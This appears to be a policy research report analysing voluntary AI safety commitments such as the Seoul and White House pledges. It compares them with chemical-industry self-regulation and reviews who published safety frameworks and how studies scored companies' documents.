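|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | None required | Expulsion in principle; general fear of regulation after Bhopal | Reported emissions and accidents | Pollution no lower and perhaps higher; fewer accidents at first |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Compulsory certification | Certification became a duty of membership | Reported emissions and accidents | No clear change in accidents; some evidence of lower pollution |
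| 33/50 | No certifier, but public emissions data | None for refusing | Reported emissions | Studies disagree |
| ISO 14001 | Independent certification | Weak penalties; ordinary pollution law still applies | Reported emissions and legal compliance | Mostly better in the US, worse in one Quebec study |
| Nuclear operators | Industry assessments, with a regulator behind them | Regulator can shut a plant | Case study | Lower accident risk |

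The schemes in the table differ in their members, goals and industries as well as in outside checking, so the table doesn't establish that checking makes schemes work. Any of these differences could explain the contrast between ISO 14001 and early Responsible Care. The 2005 change to Responsible Care is the only direct test here of adding a check to an existing scheme, and its results are mixed.

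The evidence on sanctions and the threat of law is weaker still. The nuclear case had a strong regulator, but it also had very few companies, and regulation limited competition between them. Nobody can tell from one case how much each of these contributed. King and Lenox present the need for penalties from "informed outsiders" as a hypothesis. They add that a trade association may be unable to impose penalties itself, because competition law often restricts how far firms can punish one another for breaking a shared agreement.

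Measurability affects what researchers can find out as well as how firms behave. Researchers could detect the failure of early Responsible Care because a separate law made all plants report their releases, whether or not they belonged to the programme. King and Lenox think a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

### What carries over to AI

Early Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary scheme, left targets and assessment largely to the companies, as the Seoul commitments do. Its record shows that such a scheme can attract well-known companies and coincide with real progress across an industry, while its members do no better than they would have outside it. The number of signatories is therefore weak evidence that the Seoul commitments are working, and so is the fact that companies test their models more than they did in 2023.

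The difference between accidents and pollution probably applies to AI commitments as well. A pledge to protect model weights resembles the accident codes, while a promise to publish unflattering test results is more like the promise to cut routine emissions. An outside check should therefore matter more for the promise to publish test results.

These methods are much harder to apply to AI. Regulators can count pounds of arsenic, but most severe AI risks are events that have not happened. Even in the chemical industry, King and Lenox avoided using major accidents to score firms because they were too rare to be informative. Suppose a pledge halves each company's yearly chance of causing a disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Over three years, ten companies would have a 74 percent chance of no disaster without the pledge and an 86 percent chance with it, so the absence of a disaster would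 be weak evidence that the pledge had worked.

Researchers can instead record whether a company published a framework or ran a test on time. This information is useful, but it covers procedures rather than their results, and Responsible Care also had over 100 procedures.

There are also very few AI companies to study. Suppose a study compared three signatories with three similar companies that didn't sign. Even if signing made no difference, there would be a one in 20 chance that every signatory behaved better than every non-signatory. Any less clear-cut result would be weaker evidence. The chemical studies had thousands of plants and could adjust for differences in size, products and neighbourhood.

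There is also not much of a comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that a programme's effect is hard to identify when almost every firm in an industry joins at once, and most of the best-known American AI developers signed at Seoul on the same day. The instrumental variables that worked for chemicals are also mostly unavailable, because a chemical firm may own a dozen plants under different local pressures, while an AI company usually makes one central decision about when to release its flagship model.

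Before-and-after comparisons are harder for AI companies because the technology changes so quickly. A chemical plant in 1996 was often much the same as it had been in 1990 and made similar products. An AI company can replace its leading model within months, and the new model may need different tests and create stronger commercial pressure. If the company's conduct changes after it signs a pledge, the pledge is only one of several possible causes.

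The chemical industry also had time to correct Responsible Care. The programme's first major statistical evaluation appeared about a decade after it began, and certification became compulsory about five years later. Researchers studying AI pledges can't wait for long series of data, so they have to rely more on decisions with known dates within the same company, especially where the pledge stayed the same but suddenly became harder or easier to keep.

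## Which AI companies published safety frameworks, and when

One of the Seoul promises was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. It is easy to tell when a company did this, and METR keeps a running list of those that have. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve signatories with a framework and six without one. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents of a different kind.

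| Company | Signed | First safety framework | Against the deadline of 10 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 21 May 2024 | September 2023 | About 17 months early |
| OpenAI | 21 May 2024 | December 2023 | About 14 months early |
| Google (DeepMind) | 21 May 2024 | May 2024, before the Seoul summit | About 9 months early |
| Magic | 7 February 2025 | July 2024 | About 7 months early |
| Naver | 21 May 2024 | 2024 | At least 1 month early |
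| Meta | 21 May 2024 | February 2025 | On time |
| G42 | 21 May 2024 | February 2025 | On time |
| Cohere | 21 May 2024 | February 2025 | On time |
| Microsoft | 21 May 2024 | February 2025 | On time |
| Amazon | 21 May 2024 | February 2025 | On time |
| xAI | 21 May 2024 | Draft on 10 February 2025, finished version on 20 August 2025 | Draft on the day, finished version 6 months late |
| Nvidia | 7 February 2025 | February or March 2025 | Up to 7 weeks late |
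| IBM | 21 May 2024 | None, but a summary of its existing AI governance | No framework by December 2025 |
| Samsung | 21 May 2024 | None of this kind, but a safety framework for AI on its devices | No framework for severe risks by December 2025 |
| Mistral AI | 21 May 2024 | None | Still missing in June 2026, almost 16 months late |
| Zhipu | 21 May 2024 | None | Still missing in June 2026, almost 16 months late |
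| Inflection AI | 21 May 2024 | None | Still missing in December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | 21 May 2024 | None | Still missing in December 2025 |
| MiniMax | 7 February 2025 | None | Still missing in December 2025 |
| 01.ai | 7 February 2025 | None | Still missing in December 2025 |

Nvidia's publication date is an estimate. An earlier version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes xAI's draft but lists Nvidia among the companies without a framework. By the end of March, METR counted twelve companies with frameworks. Nvidia therefore seems to have published its framework between those two counts, unless METR was slow to notice it.

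The entries for Mistral and Zhipu come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The index doesn't cover IBM, Samsung or the last four companies in the table, and any of these six may have published a framework during 2026.

### How many frameworks the pledge can have caused

Twelve of the twenty signatories (60 percent) have published frameworks, but some wrote theirs before signing the pledge. These include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Magic, which published in July 2024, about seven months before it signed. Signing can't have caused Magic to write its framework, although the example set by the companies that signed at Seoul might have.

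Excluding these four, sixteen companies had no framework when they signed, and eight of them later published one. (This group differs from the sixteen companies that signed at Seoul.)

| What counts | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any published document, including those of IBM and Samsung | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| A safety framework, among the original Seoul signatories | 10 of 16 | 63% |
| A safety framework, among all signatories | 12 of 20 | 60% |
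| A safety framework, among the later signatories | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| A first framework, among companies that had none before Seoul | 9 of 17 | 53% |
| A first framework, among companies that had none when they signed | 8 of 16 | 50% |
| The same, but finished by the deadline | 6 of 16 | 38% |

Signing the pledge can therefore have led at most eight companies to publish their first framework. The number is probably lower, because some of them might have written one anyway. Three of their main competitors already had, and Magic published one without having promised to. The pledge could also have affected the companies that already had frameworks, for example by making it more embarrassing to withdraw them, but dates of first publication can't show that.

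It is somewhat unfair to judge Nvidia, MiniMax and 01.ai by the last row, because they had only three days to finish a framework before the deadline. Of the thirteen companies that signed at Seoul without a framework, six (46 percent) finished one by the deadline, and a seventh, xAI, finished one later.

### The rush before Paris

Six of those seven companies, all but Naver, first published something in the ten days up to the opening of the Paris summit. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon released complete frameworks, and xAI released its draft. The companies had signed the commitments 265 days before the summit. If all seven had published at random times over that period, we would expect about 0.26 publications in the last ten days rather than six.

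The deadline almost certainly affected when these companies published, but it is less clear whether it affected how many did. A company that had planned to publish in April could have published earlier to meet the deadline, and the summit was also a good opportunity for publicity. Google DeepMind, which had already kept this promise, released a revised framework at about the same time.

METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025 and still counted twelve in December. In those nine months, xAI finished its framework, but no other signatory published its first one. This counts against the idea that the remaining companies only needed more time. A company short of specialists might well have taken a year or eighteen months instead of nine, but then a few late frameworks should have appeared during 2025. More likely, missing the deadline had very few consequences for these companies, and they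 had no second deadline to meet.

### xAI's draft and its missed dates

xAI met the deadline only on a generous reading. The eight-page draft that xAI (2025) published on 10 February applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it exempted every model that xAI was then selling or building. It named the tests that xAI might use but gave the pass marks as "X%", with a suggested figure beside each.

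On a test of practical virology, for example, the suggested limit was 15 percent. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities, and the best language models of January 2025 scored 35.4 percent. That limit would have been demanding, since a model as knowledgeable as the leading ones would have needed safeguards that cut its score by more than half. But xAI had not adopted that limit or any other. The draft would count safeguards as adequate only if a model's scores stayed within the limits, so without limits no score could count as a failure. xAI also wrote that its plans for evaluating and preventing loss of control were not yet fully developed.

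xAI promised an updated version within three months. Ten days later, xAI reissued the draft with a new date and the same promise, so the three months ended on either 10 May or 20 May, depending on which version one starts from. It missed both dates. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that a watchdog group had noticed the first. In July, Fortune (2025) covered criticism of xAI for providing no safety report on its new model, Grok 4.

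xAI dated the finished framework 20 August 2025, which was 191 days after the Seoul deadline and 102 days after the earlier of its own two dates. This version no longer applied only to future models. It also replaced at least one of the placeholders. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test of honesty.

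Four months later, legal requirements began to affect which companies had a framework. On 30 December 2025, xAI issued a new framework, stating that it complied with California's AI transparency act. The act, which took effect two days later, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework. xAI now has a version dated 30 June 2026, but this is poor evidence that it is still keeping the Seoul pledge voluntarily. The same is true of any other American signatory the act covers.

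### The Chinese signatories

None of the three Chinese signatories is among the twelve companies with a framework, although Zhipu had as much time to write one as Meta or Microsoft.

Organisers approached Chinese developers about signing the commitments before the Seoul summit, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment. Only Zhipu signed, though Singer thinks the others may still have been interested.

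In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments organised by an industry alliance guided by a government ministry. Singer found that the text closely resembled the Seoul commitments and was identical in places. Both sets of signatories promised to red-team their models, be open about what the models can and can't do, and set up internal structures for managing safety. The Chinese text has more on protecting data and infrastructure and on open-source models, while the Seoul text is mainly about setting limits on severe risk and deciding in advance what to do if a model crosses them. Singer suggests that such limits may have looked too restrictive to a government trying to encourage its AI industry.

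That difference affects who appears on METR's list. The Chinese signatories promised, among other things, to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. A company could do both thoroughly without writing the kind of document METR counts. The organisers revised the text in July 2025, and five more companies joined. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the organisers now ask companies to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", which is closer to what the Seoul text covers.

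Chinese law already requires companies to register many public AI services and pass a security assessment before release. These assessments mostly cover content and ordinary security, but a company that has to satisfy a regulator at home may see little benefit in writing a public document for foreign governments.

Indifference to severe risks and the lack of a template both seem poor explanations for why Zhipu has not published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute calls Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers, and it was one of only five companies to answer the institute's questionnaire. Its chief executive also signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. None of the other eight companies' leaders had signed. Zhipu has also had a Chinese template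 since July 2025, when the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a risk management framework for other developers to adopt.

DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign the Seoul commitments, have not published safety frameworks either. So far, signing has made no visible difference to whether Chinese companies publish frameworks.

### Why the counts differ

The Midas Project, the watchdog that noticed xAI's missed date, assessed the sixteen original Seoul signatories soon after the deadline. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker used a stricter test than METR's list because it required each company to have publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. The tracker also gave letter grades, which are partly subjective, for the quality of each written policy and, where there was evidence, for how the company had carried it out.

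On 19 February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen companies had fallen short on at least one component. Six received an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague at all the companies, including those that had published their frameworks well before the deadline.

This result is easy to confuse with METR's, because ten of the original sixteen companies had also published a framework by then, if one counts xAI's draft. Both figures can be right, because the ten companies that fell short presumably include the six without a framework and four that published something The Midas Project considered incomplete. Its announcement names Meta and xAI among the companies that failed.

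Some trackers differ only because they cover different companies or dates. METR's earlier list has eleven frameworks because it predates Nvidia's, and it would have ten without xAI's draft. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had no framework in December 2025 if IBM and Samsung count as having none. Five of the seven signatories in the Future of Life Institute's index have published frameworks (71 percent), compared with seven of the thirteen it leaves out (54 percent).

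Other sources count the frameworks correctly but misdate them. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), written by independent experts for policymakers, states that twelve companies published frameworks in 2025, but only seven of them first did so that year. According to Gallagher, the report's 2026 edition makes the looser claim that twelve companies "published or updated" a framework in 2025. But METR records no update from Magic or Naver, whose frameworks date from 2024, so even this count should be ten. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes the twelve frameworks as published following the Seoul summit, although three came before it. These errors are small, but they all make the pledge appear to have produced more frameworks than it could have.

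### How well the explanations of timing fit

The first four companies in the table already had frameworks when they promised to publish them, so their earlier frameworks explain their compliance almost by definition. The other explanations are better tested on the sixteen companies that had no framework then.

| Group | Published, all signatories | Published, those with no framework when they signed |
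|---|---|---|
| American | 9 of 11 | 5 of 7 |
| From elsewhere | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Technology giants (Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, IBM, Samsung) | 5 of 7 | 4 of 6 |
| Other companies | 7 of 13 | 4 of 10 |

The largest difference in the table is by home country, but even this could be chance. If nationality had no influence on which eight of the sixteen companies published a framework, at least five of the eight would still be American about one time in six. Companies from the same country also behaved differently. In South Korea, whose government co-hosted the Seoul summit, Naver published a framework and Samsung wrote something else. In the United Arab Emirates, G42 published one and the Technology Innovation Institute did not.

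Mistral, a French company, promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework but missed the deadline set by a summit in Paris. It may have written one without publishing it, since it has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers of the most capable models to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. Giving the office a framework wouldn't fulfil the Seoul promise to publish one.

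Large companies were only somewhat more likely than small ones to publish a safety framework. IBM has far more staff and money than Magic, a start-up, yet Magic wrote a framework before it had signed a pledge. The two large companies that did not publish one at least released a related document, which may mean that they felt more pressure to show something.

Business model is a plausible explanation for some of the missing frameworks. Mistral, Zhipu, 01.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute are known for releasing model weights that anyone can download. Once a developer has released weights, it can't recall the model or add safeguards to other people's copies, so it is harder to promise that the model will stay below a risk threshold. Meta was also known for releasing weights when it signed, but it published a framework on time.

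These characteristics overlap, which makes their effects hard to separate. The four giants that published their first framework after signing are all American, and the four open-weight developers that did not publish are all from other countries. To try to remove the effect of size, one could compare only the smaller companies that had no framework when they signed. Of the two American companies in this group, xAI published and Inflection did not. Three of the eight companies from other countries published. With only two American companies, a framework from Inflection would be enough to raise the American rate from 50 to 100 percent.

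The deadline is the best-supported explanation, because six publications in ten days are very unlikely to be a coincidence, and that count doesn't depend on how one groups the companies. But every signatory faced the same deadline, so it can't explain why Cohere met it and Mistral did not. Data on twenty companies can't settle that, or show how many frameworks companies would have published without the pledge. Companies that organisers approached but that declined to sign would make a much better comparison group, particularly if some later published a framework anyway.

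## What scoring studies found in company documents

Published safety frameworks range from detailed plans to a few vague pages. Three groups of researchers have scored the content of AI companies' documents, and all three rank Anthropic and OpenAI as the top two. The scores depend heavily on what a company chooses to write down, so they are better evidence about its documents than about its conduct.

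### Scores on the White House commitments

In August 2025, Wang and colleagues published scores for all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments. They scored each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, so leaks, news reports and outside tests didn't count. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

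Two of the researchers independently scored each company on every indicator, and they agreed in 363 of the 480 cases (75.6 percent). Two people who each awarded half the points at random would agree about half the time, so this rate is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. The whole team then settled the other 117 cases by discussion. That is about seven cases per company, so one company's lead of one or two points over another means very little.

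On average, companies satisfied 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 25 of 30 (83 percent), followed by Anthropic (80 percent), Google (77 percent) and Microsoft (73 percent). Apple scored lowest at 13 percent.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies with no points |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 0 |
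| Information sharing | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Model-weight security | 23% | 10 |

Results varied widely within individual commitments, which the averages don't show. All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing safety standards, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. But only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

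### How silence becomes a zero

One of the three indicators for model-weight security is an insider threat detection programme, which looks for employees who might steal or leak a model. To earn the point, a company had to show that it runs such a programme for its own models or AI services.

| Company | What the scorers found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its Responsible Scaling Policy indicates that an insider risk programme exists | 1 |
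| Meta | It stated an intention to set one up but gave no evidence of having done so | 0 |
| IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce | They provide related services to customers but don't clearly disclose using them on their own models | 0 |
| OpenAI | No evidence | 0 |
| Palantir | It does not appear to develop frontier models | 1 by default |

The other nine companies also scored 0, so only two of the sixteen got the point. Anthropic was one of them, and it earned two of the three points for model-weight security, which gave it 67 percent on that commitment.

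None of the fourteen zeros was given because a company admitted it had no such programme. Google may well watch for insiders who could steal its Gemini models. If it does, publishing one paragraph about the programme would raise its total from 23 points to 24, level with Anthropic, without making the models any safer.

Incomplete documentation can also place a company below one that has done less. A company that does 24 of the 30 things but documents only 15 would score 50 percent, while one that does 18 and documents them all would score 60 percent.

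Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences. They still think it fair to judge public promises on public evidence, and point out that each security indicator was satisfied by at least one company, so some disclosure must be possible. This is a good argument for asking companies to disclose more, but the absence of a document is not evidence that a company lacks security.

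Companies that disclose something can still miss a point over a detail. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for internal red-teaming, because it hadn't shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Scores can also be too high. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The scorers gave credit for helpful steps without subtracting any for conduct that worked against them.

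### Points for promises that do not apply

Watermarking has the highest average score partly because half the companies received full marks automatically. The commitment covers AI-generated audio and images, and eight of the sixteen companies had no flagship model that produced either, so the scorers gave each of them all four points. The other eight averaged about 84 percent, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment. Apple, the only company to score zero, had said it intended to label AI-generated images but had not shown that it did.

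Default points also explain why the paper gives two different averages for model-weight security, 17 percent in its abstract and 22.9 percent in its results. Its table of scores gives Palantir all three points by default, for a total of 11 of 48, or 22.9 percent. The lower figure matches a count in which Palantir gets no points (8 of 48), and the abstract has eleven companies at zero where the table has ten. Only the 22.9 percent figure is consistent with the published scores, since the overall mean of 53 percent also includes Palantir's three points. But a company with no frontier models to protect should arguably be left out of the average, which is about 18 percent without Palantir.

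Indicators that a company satisfied only by default raised the later signatories' scores most. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6 percent. Without those indicators, the July average falls slightly to 68 percent and the September average falls to 38 percent, so the gap grows from 24 percentage points to 30.

### Whether early signatories did better because they signed

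Wang and colleagues suggest that the July group's business practices matched the commitments better. These early signatories did not have much more time to comply, and both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring ended.

The companies' scores divide even more clearly by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, than by date of signing. Its six members (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) averaged 74.4 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent. Membership itself earned a company a point on each of two information-sharing indicators, which explains part of the gap. Without those indicators, the averages are still about 73 and 42 percent.

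The Forum's six members all signed in July 2023. The only other company in the July group was Inflection, which scored 37 percent, below the September average. So the July group's lead comes entirely from the Forum's members, and crediting it to early signing would be a mistake. The members were developing some of the most capable models and had more reason than Adobe or Salesforce to test for severe risks, whether or not they had signed.

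Companies earned some of their points for work that the pledge can't have caused. Meta earned one for a climate partnership with Carnegie Mellon University and another for a course in deep learning, both based on documents from 2022. One of Salesforce's points is based on a page from 2019. The scorers' automated search also covered what companies had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed.

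The pledge may have influenced what companies wrote more than what they did. All seven July signatories published some account of how they were meeting the commitments, but of the September signatories, only Salesforce did. Such an account would tend to raise a company's score even if it described practices that predated the pledge.

A before-and-after comparison would need scores for the same companies as of June 2023, and nobody has published them. The existing evidence suggests that the two groups differ more because of their earlier practices than because of the pledge.

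### What safety frameworks commit companies to

The White House study checked whether companies had documented particular actions. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which researchers at SaferAI released in December 2025 and later revised, instead measures how much the text of each framework binds the company that wrote it. It scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion is scored from 0 to 100 percent, and firm commitments score higher than optional ones.

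Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent and G42 at 24 percent. Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. These percentages are not comparable with the White House scores, because the SaferAI researchers chose a standard that no AI company was likely to meet yet. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

If a company adopted the best provision from the twelve frameworks on every criterion, it would score 54 percent, three times the median. For example, Anthropic scores 75 percent for having an executive responsible for risk and 25 percent for having a risk committee on its board, while OpenAI scores 0 and 90 percent, respectively. If the two criteria had equal weight, Anthropic would average 50 percent and OpenAI 45 percent. A company that copied Anthropic's provision on the first and OpenAI's on the second would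 average 82.5 percent.

Each provision already has at least one company committed to it, which is fairly strong evidence against the claim that better frameworks are impossible at present. It doesn't prove that one company could carry out all the provisions together. Some of these commitments may also come from companies that face little pressure to act on them. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that the researchers count as leading in model capabilities.

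Companies have the most room to improve in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. A framework with the best available provisions would score 75 percent on governance, but the median framework scores 20 percent. For analysing and evaluating risk, the figures are 39 and 17 percent. The researchers' plausible explanation is that companies can borrow audit and risk committees from banking, but nobody has yet worked out good ways to measure many AI risks.

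#### Wording that leaves the decision open

A framework can describe a serious response without committing the company to it. Under xAI's framework, for example, the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk is material and unjustifiable. Because "may" also lets xAI keep the system running, an outsider could not show that doing so broke the commitment. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI tied for the highest score on commitments to halt, at just 50 percent.

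Several frameworks also make a company's duties depend on its competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which the SaferAI researchers scored, the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival had released a similarly dangerous model without them. Such clauses are sensible in one respect, because holding back one model may achieve little if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if every company relies on such a clause, one careless release could loosen the rules for all of them.

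Even fairly precise frameworks leave out how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's figures for misuse are much lower, at more than one hundred deaths or $1 billion. Neither company says what probability of such harm it would accept, though a one-in-a-thousand chance would call for very different safeguards than a one-in-a-million chance.

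#### Who can overrule the people launching a model

Independent oversight matters because the executive who wants to launch a product may also judge whether it is safe. The median score for having an executive risk officer is zero. Anthropic comes closest with its Responsible Scaling Officer, although its framework doesn't make clear whether this person is meant to make decisions or challenge them. Seven of the twelve frameworks score zero on internal audit, and only G42 has a dedicated risk committee of managers.

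OpenAI and Naver score 90 percent on board-level oversight. OpenAI's framework allows its board to reverse leadership's decisions, which is a real check, at least on paper. No company commits in its framework to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

A low governance score may again reflect what a company left out of one document. Microsoft and Amazon are large, long-established corporations with plenty of experience of audit and governance, yet they score only 25 and 21 percent in this category. The researchers assessed only the frameworks, so they could not give credit for structures described elsewhere. This was reasonable, since companies are supposed to make these commitments in their frameworks, but it means that a company may have a risk officer its framework doesn't mention.

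#### Two frameworks that became less specific

xAI and Google DeepMind changed their frameworks while the study was under way, which allowed the researchers to compare versions.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Commits to having outside red teams test its safeguards | Says it may give outside teams unredacted documents, with no commitment to outside testing |
| xAI | Commits to notifying law enforcement immediately | Says it "may notify" law enforcement |
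| Google DeepMind | Gives doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerous acceleration in AI research | Refers to acceleration "from historical rates", with no figure |
| Google DeepMind | Names three internal councils that oversee the framework | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind | Has no provision about competitors' risk | Lets it consider how much risk its model adds relative to competitors' when deciding on deployment |

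These changes lowered the companies' scores, and the SaferAI researchers found no clear justification for them. For xAI, the researchers compared a February 2025 draft with the finished framework from that August, so some of its promises never got beyond a draft. The finished version also dropped the draft's capability thresholds, which Grok 4, released in July, exceeded on cyber tests. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't establish why xAI removed the thresholds. A company may also simplify a public document while keeping or strengthening its internal rules.

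### The AI Safety Index and how the rankings compare

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more than safety frameworks. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks, risk assessment, current harms and how companies share information. The reviewers used survey answers as well as public evidence, so a company could get credit for things it had not published.

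eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic again came first, with 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Anthropic got a C+ and the other two got Cs, but Anthropic was only 0.04 short of a B- and OpenAI only 0.02 short of a C+. The best grade for safety frameworks alone was a B-. For existential safety, which concerns the control of future AI at or above human level, no company did better than a D+ and six got an F.

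| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Text of safety framework (SaferAI) | AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+, 1st of 9 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C, 2nd |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C, 3rd |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 4th |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not covered |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not covered |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not covered |
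| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not covered |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% | F, 7th |

The first two columns rank the eight companies they share in a similar order. The rank correlation is about 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order, so neither ranking is likely to be just a product of one team's judgement. But a company that publishes long, careful documents will tend to do well in both studies, so they are not independent checks on conduct.

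Studies differ on whether Google DeepMind or Meta ranks higher. Meta scores one point higher on the text of its framework, mostly because it describes possible disasters and its monitoring after release in more detail. The AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, look beyond the framework, and both rank Google DeepMind higher. AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Meta could therefore have a slightly stronger written policy but a weaker record overall.

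xAI shows the same problem more sharply. Its framework scores close to the median and gets 75 percent for promising to disclose risk information, one of the best results on that criterion. But the SaferAI researchers themselves note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, despite having committed to share them. Their method scores the promise and takes nothing off for breaking it.

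Rankings in the Index can also change within months, so a company's place in one edition is not a settled fact about it. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the December 2025 edition, in which reviewers assessed eight companies. Seven months later, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

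Not answering the survey probably affects these grades too. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, and none had answered it, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Alibaba didn't answer either but avoided an F. All five companies that answered passed. Answering may have raised their grades by giving reviewers more evidence, or companies with little to report may have been less willing to answer.

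Mistral objected that the Index doesn't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. The objection has some merit for measures that assume a company controls every copy of its model, but it is weaker for the grade on safety frameworks, since Mistral promised at Seoul to publish a framework.

### The scores against Matland's predictions

Matland's model sorts policies by how ambiguous they are and how much conflict they involve. Applied to the AI pledges, it suggested that companies would protect model weights if they had the money and report results if outsiders pressed them to. Thresholds would vary with each company's circumstances, and whether a company halted would depend on who held power inside it.

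**Model weights.** The scores do not test the prediction that similarly rich companies protect their weights about equally well, because they measure disclosure. Microsoft's 67 percent in the White House study, against zero for Apple, Meta and Nvidia, therefore does not contradict it. Amazon got only 33 percent in that study. It then published a framework with nearly three pages on security, and in the later SaferAI study it had the highest score of all twelve companies for security measures. The studies used different criteria, but it is much more likely that Amazon began describing its security than that it went from mediocre to best in a few months.

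**Public reporting.** The scores fit the prediction that companies publish flattering results more readily than awkward ones. All sixteen signatories reported what their models could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported safety evaluations for severe risks such as weapons or harm to children. A lack of money can't be the main reason, because Anthropic reported these evaluations while Apple and Nvidia did not. Outside pressure is a reasonable explanation, since the five are among the most closely watched developers. Companies with weaker models may also have seen less need to test for weapons risks. Scores from a single date can't show whether a company reports more when the pressure on it increases, which was the more important part of the prediction.

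**Thresholds and testing.** The evidence supports the prediction that early frameworks would differ in kind. Meta starts from the catastrophes it wants to prevent, while Google DeepMind links levels of capability to levels of security. Naver promises to evaluate its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, but most of the frameworks set no regular schedule. Size doesn't explain these differences, since G42 outscores Microsoft. As one would expect, they partly reflect what the companies sell. Amazon, a cloud provider, is the most detailed on security. But the frameworks already show signs of converging. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind all have some provision that measures their own risk against that of competitors, and Google DeepMind added its provision in a revision. If competition is making frameworks more alike, it seems to be in the parts that limit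 a company's obligations.

**The other White House commitments.** The watermarking commitment is clear, fairly cheap to meet and supported by an industry standard, so it should be close to administrative implementation. Companies that make images or audio scored high on it, which fits this. Eight companies got no points for rewarding people who find flaws, although that commitment is also clearly worded and a company that wants reports has good reason to advertise the reward. The eight include Apple, IBM and Nvidia, which could easily afford a programme. Apple already had one but had not extended it to its AI models. The model explains this result least well, because neither a lack of money nor an obvious conflict accounts for it. Perhaps nobody at these companies treated the promise as a task to complete.

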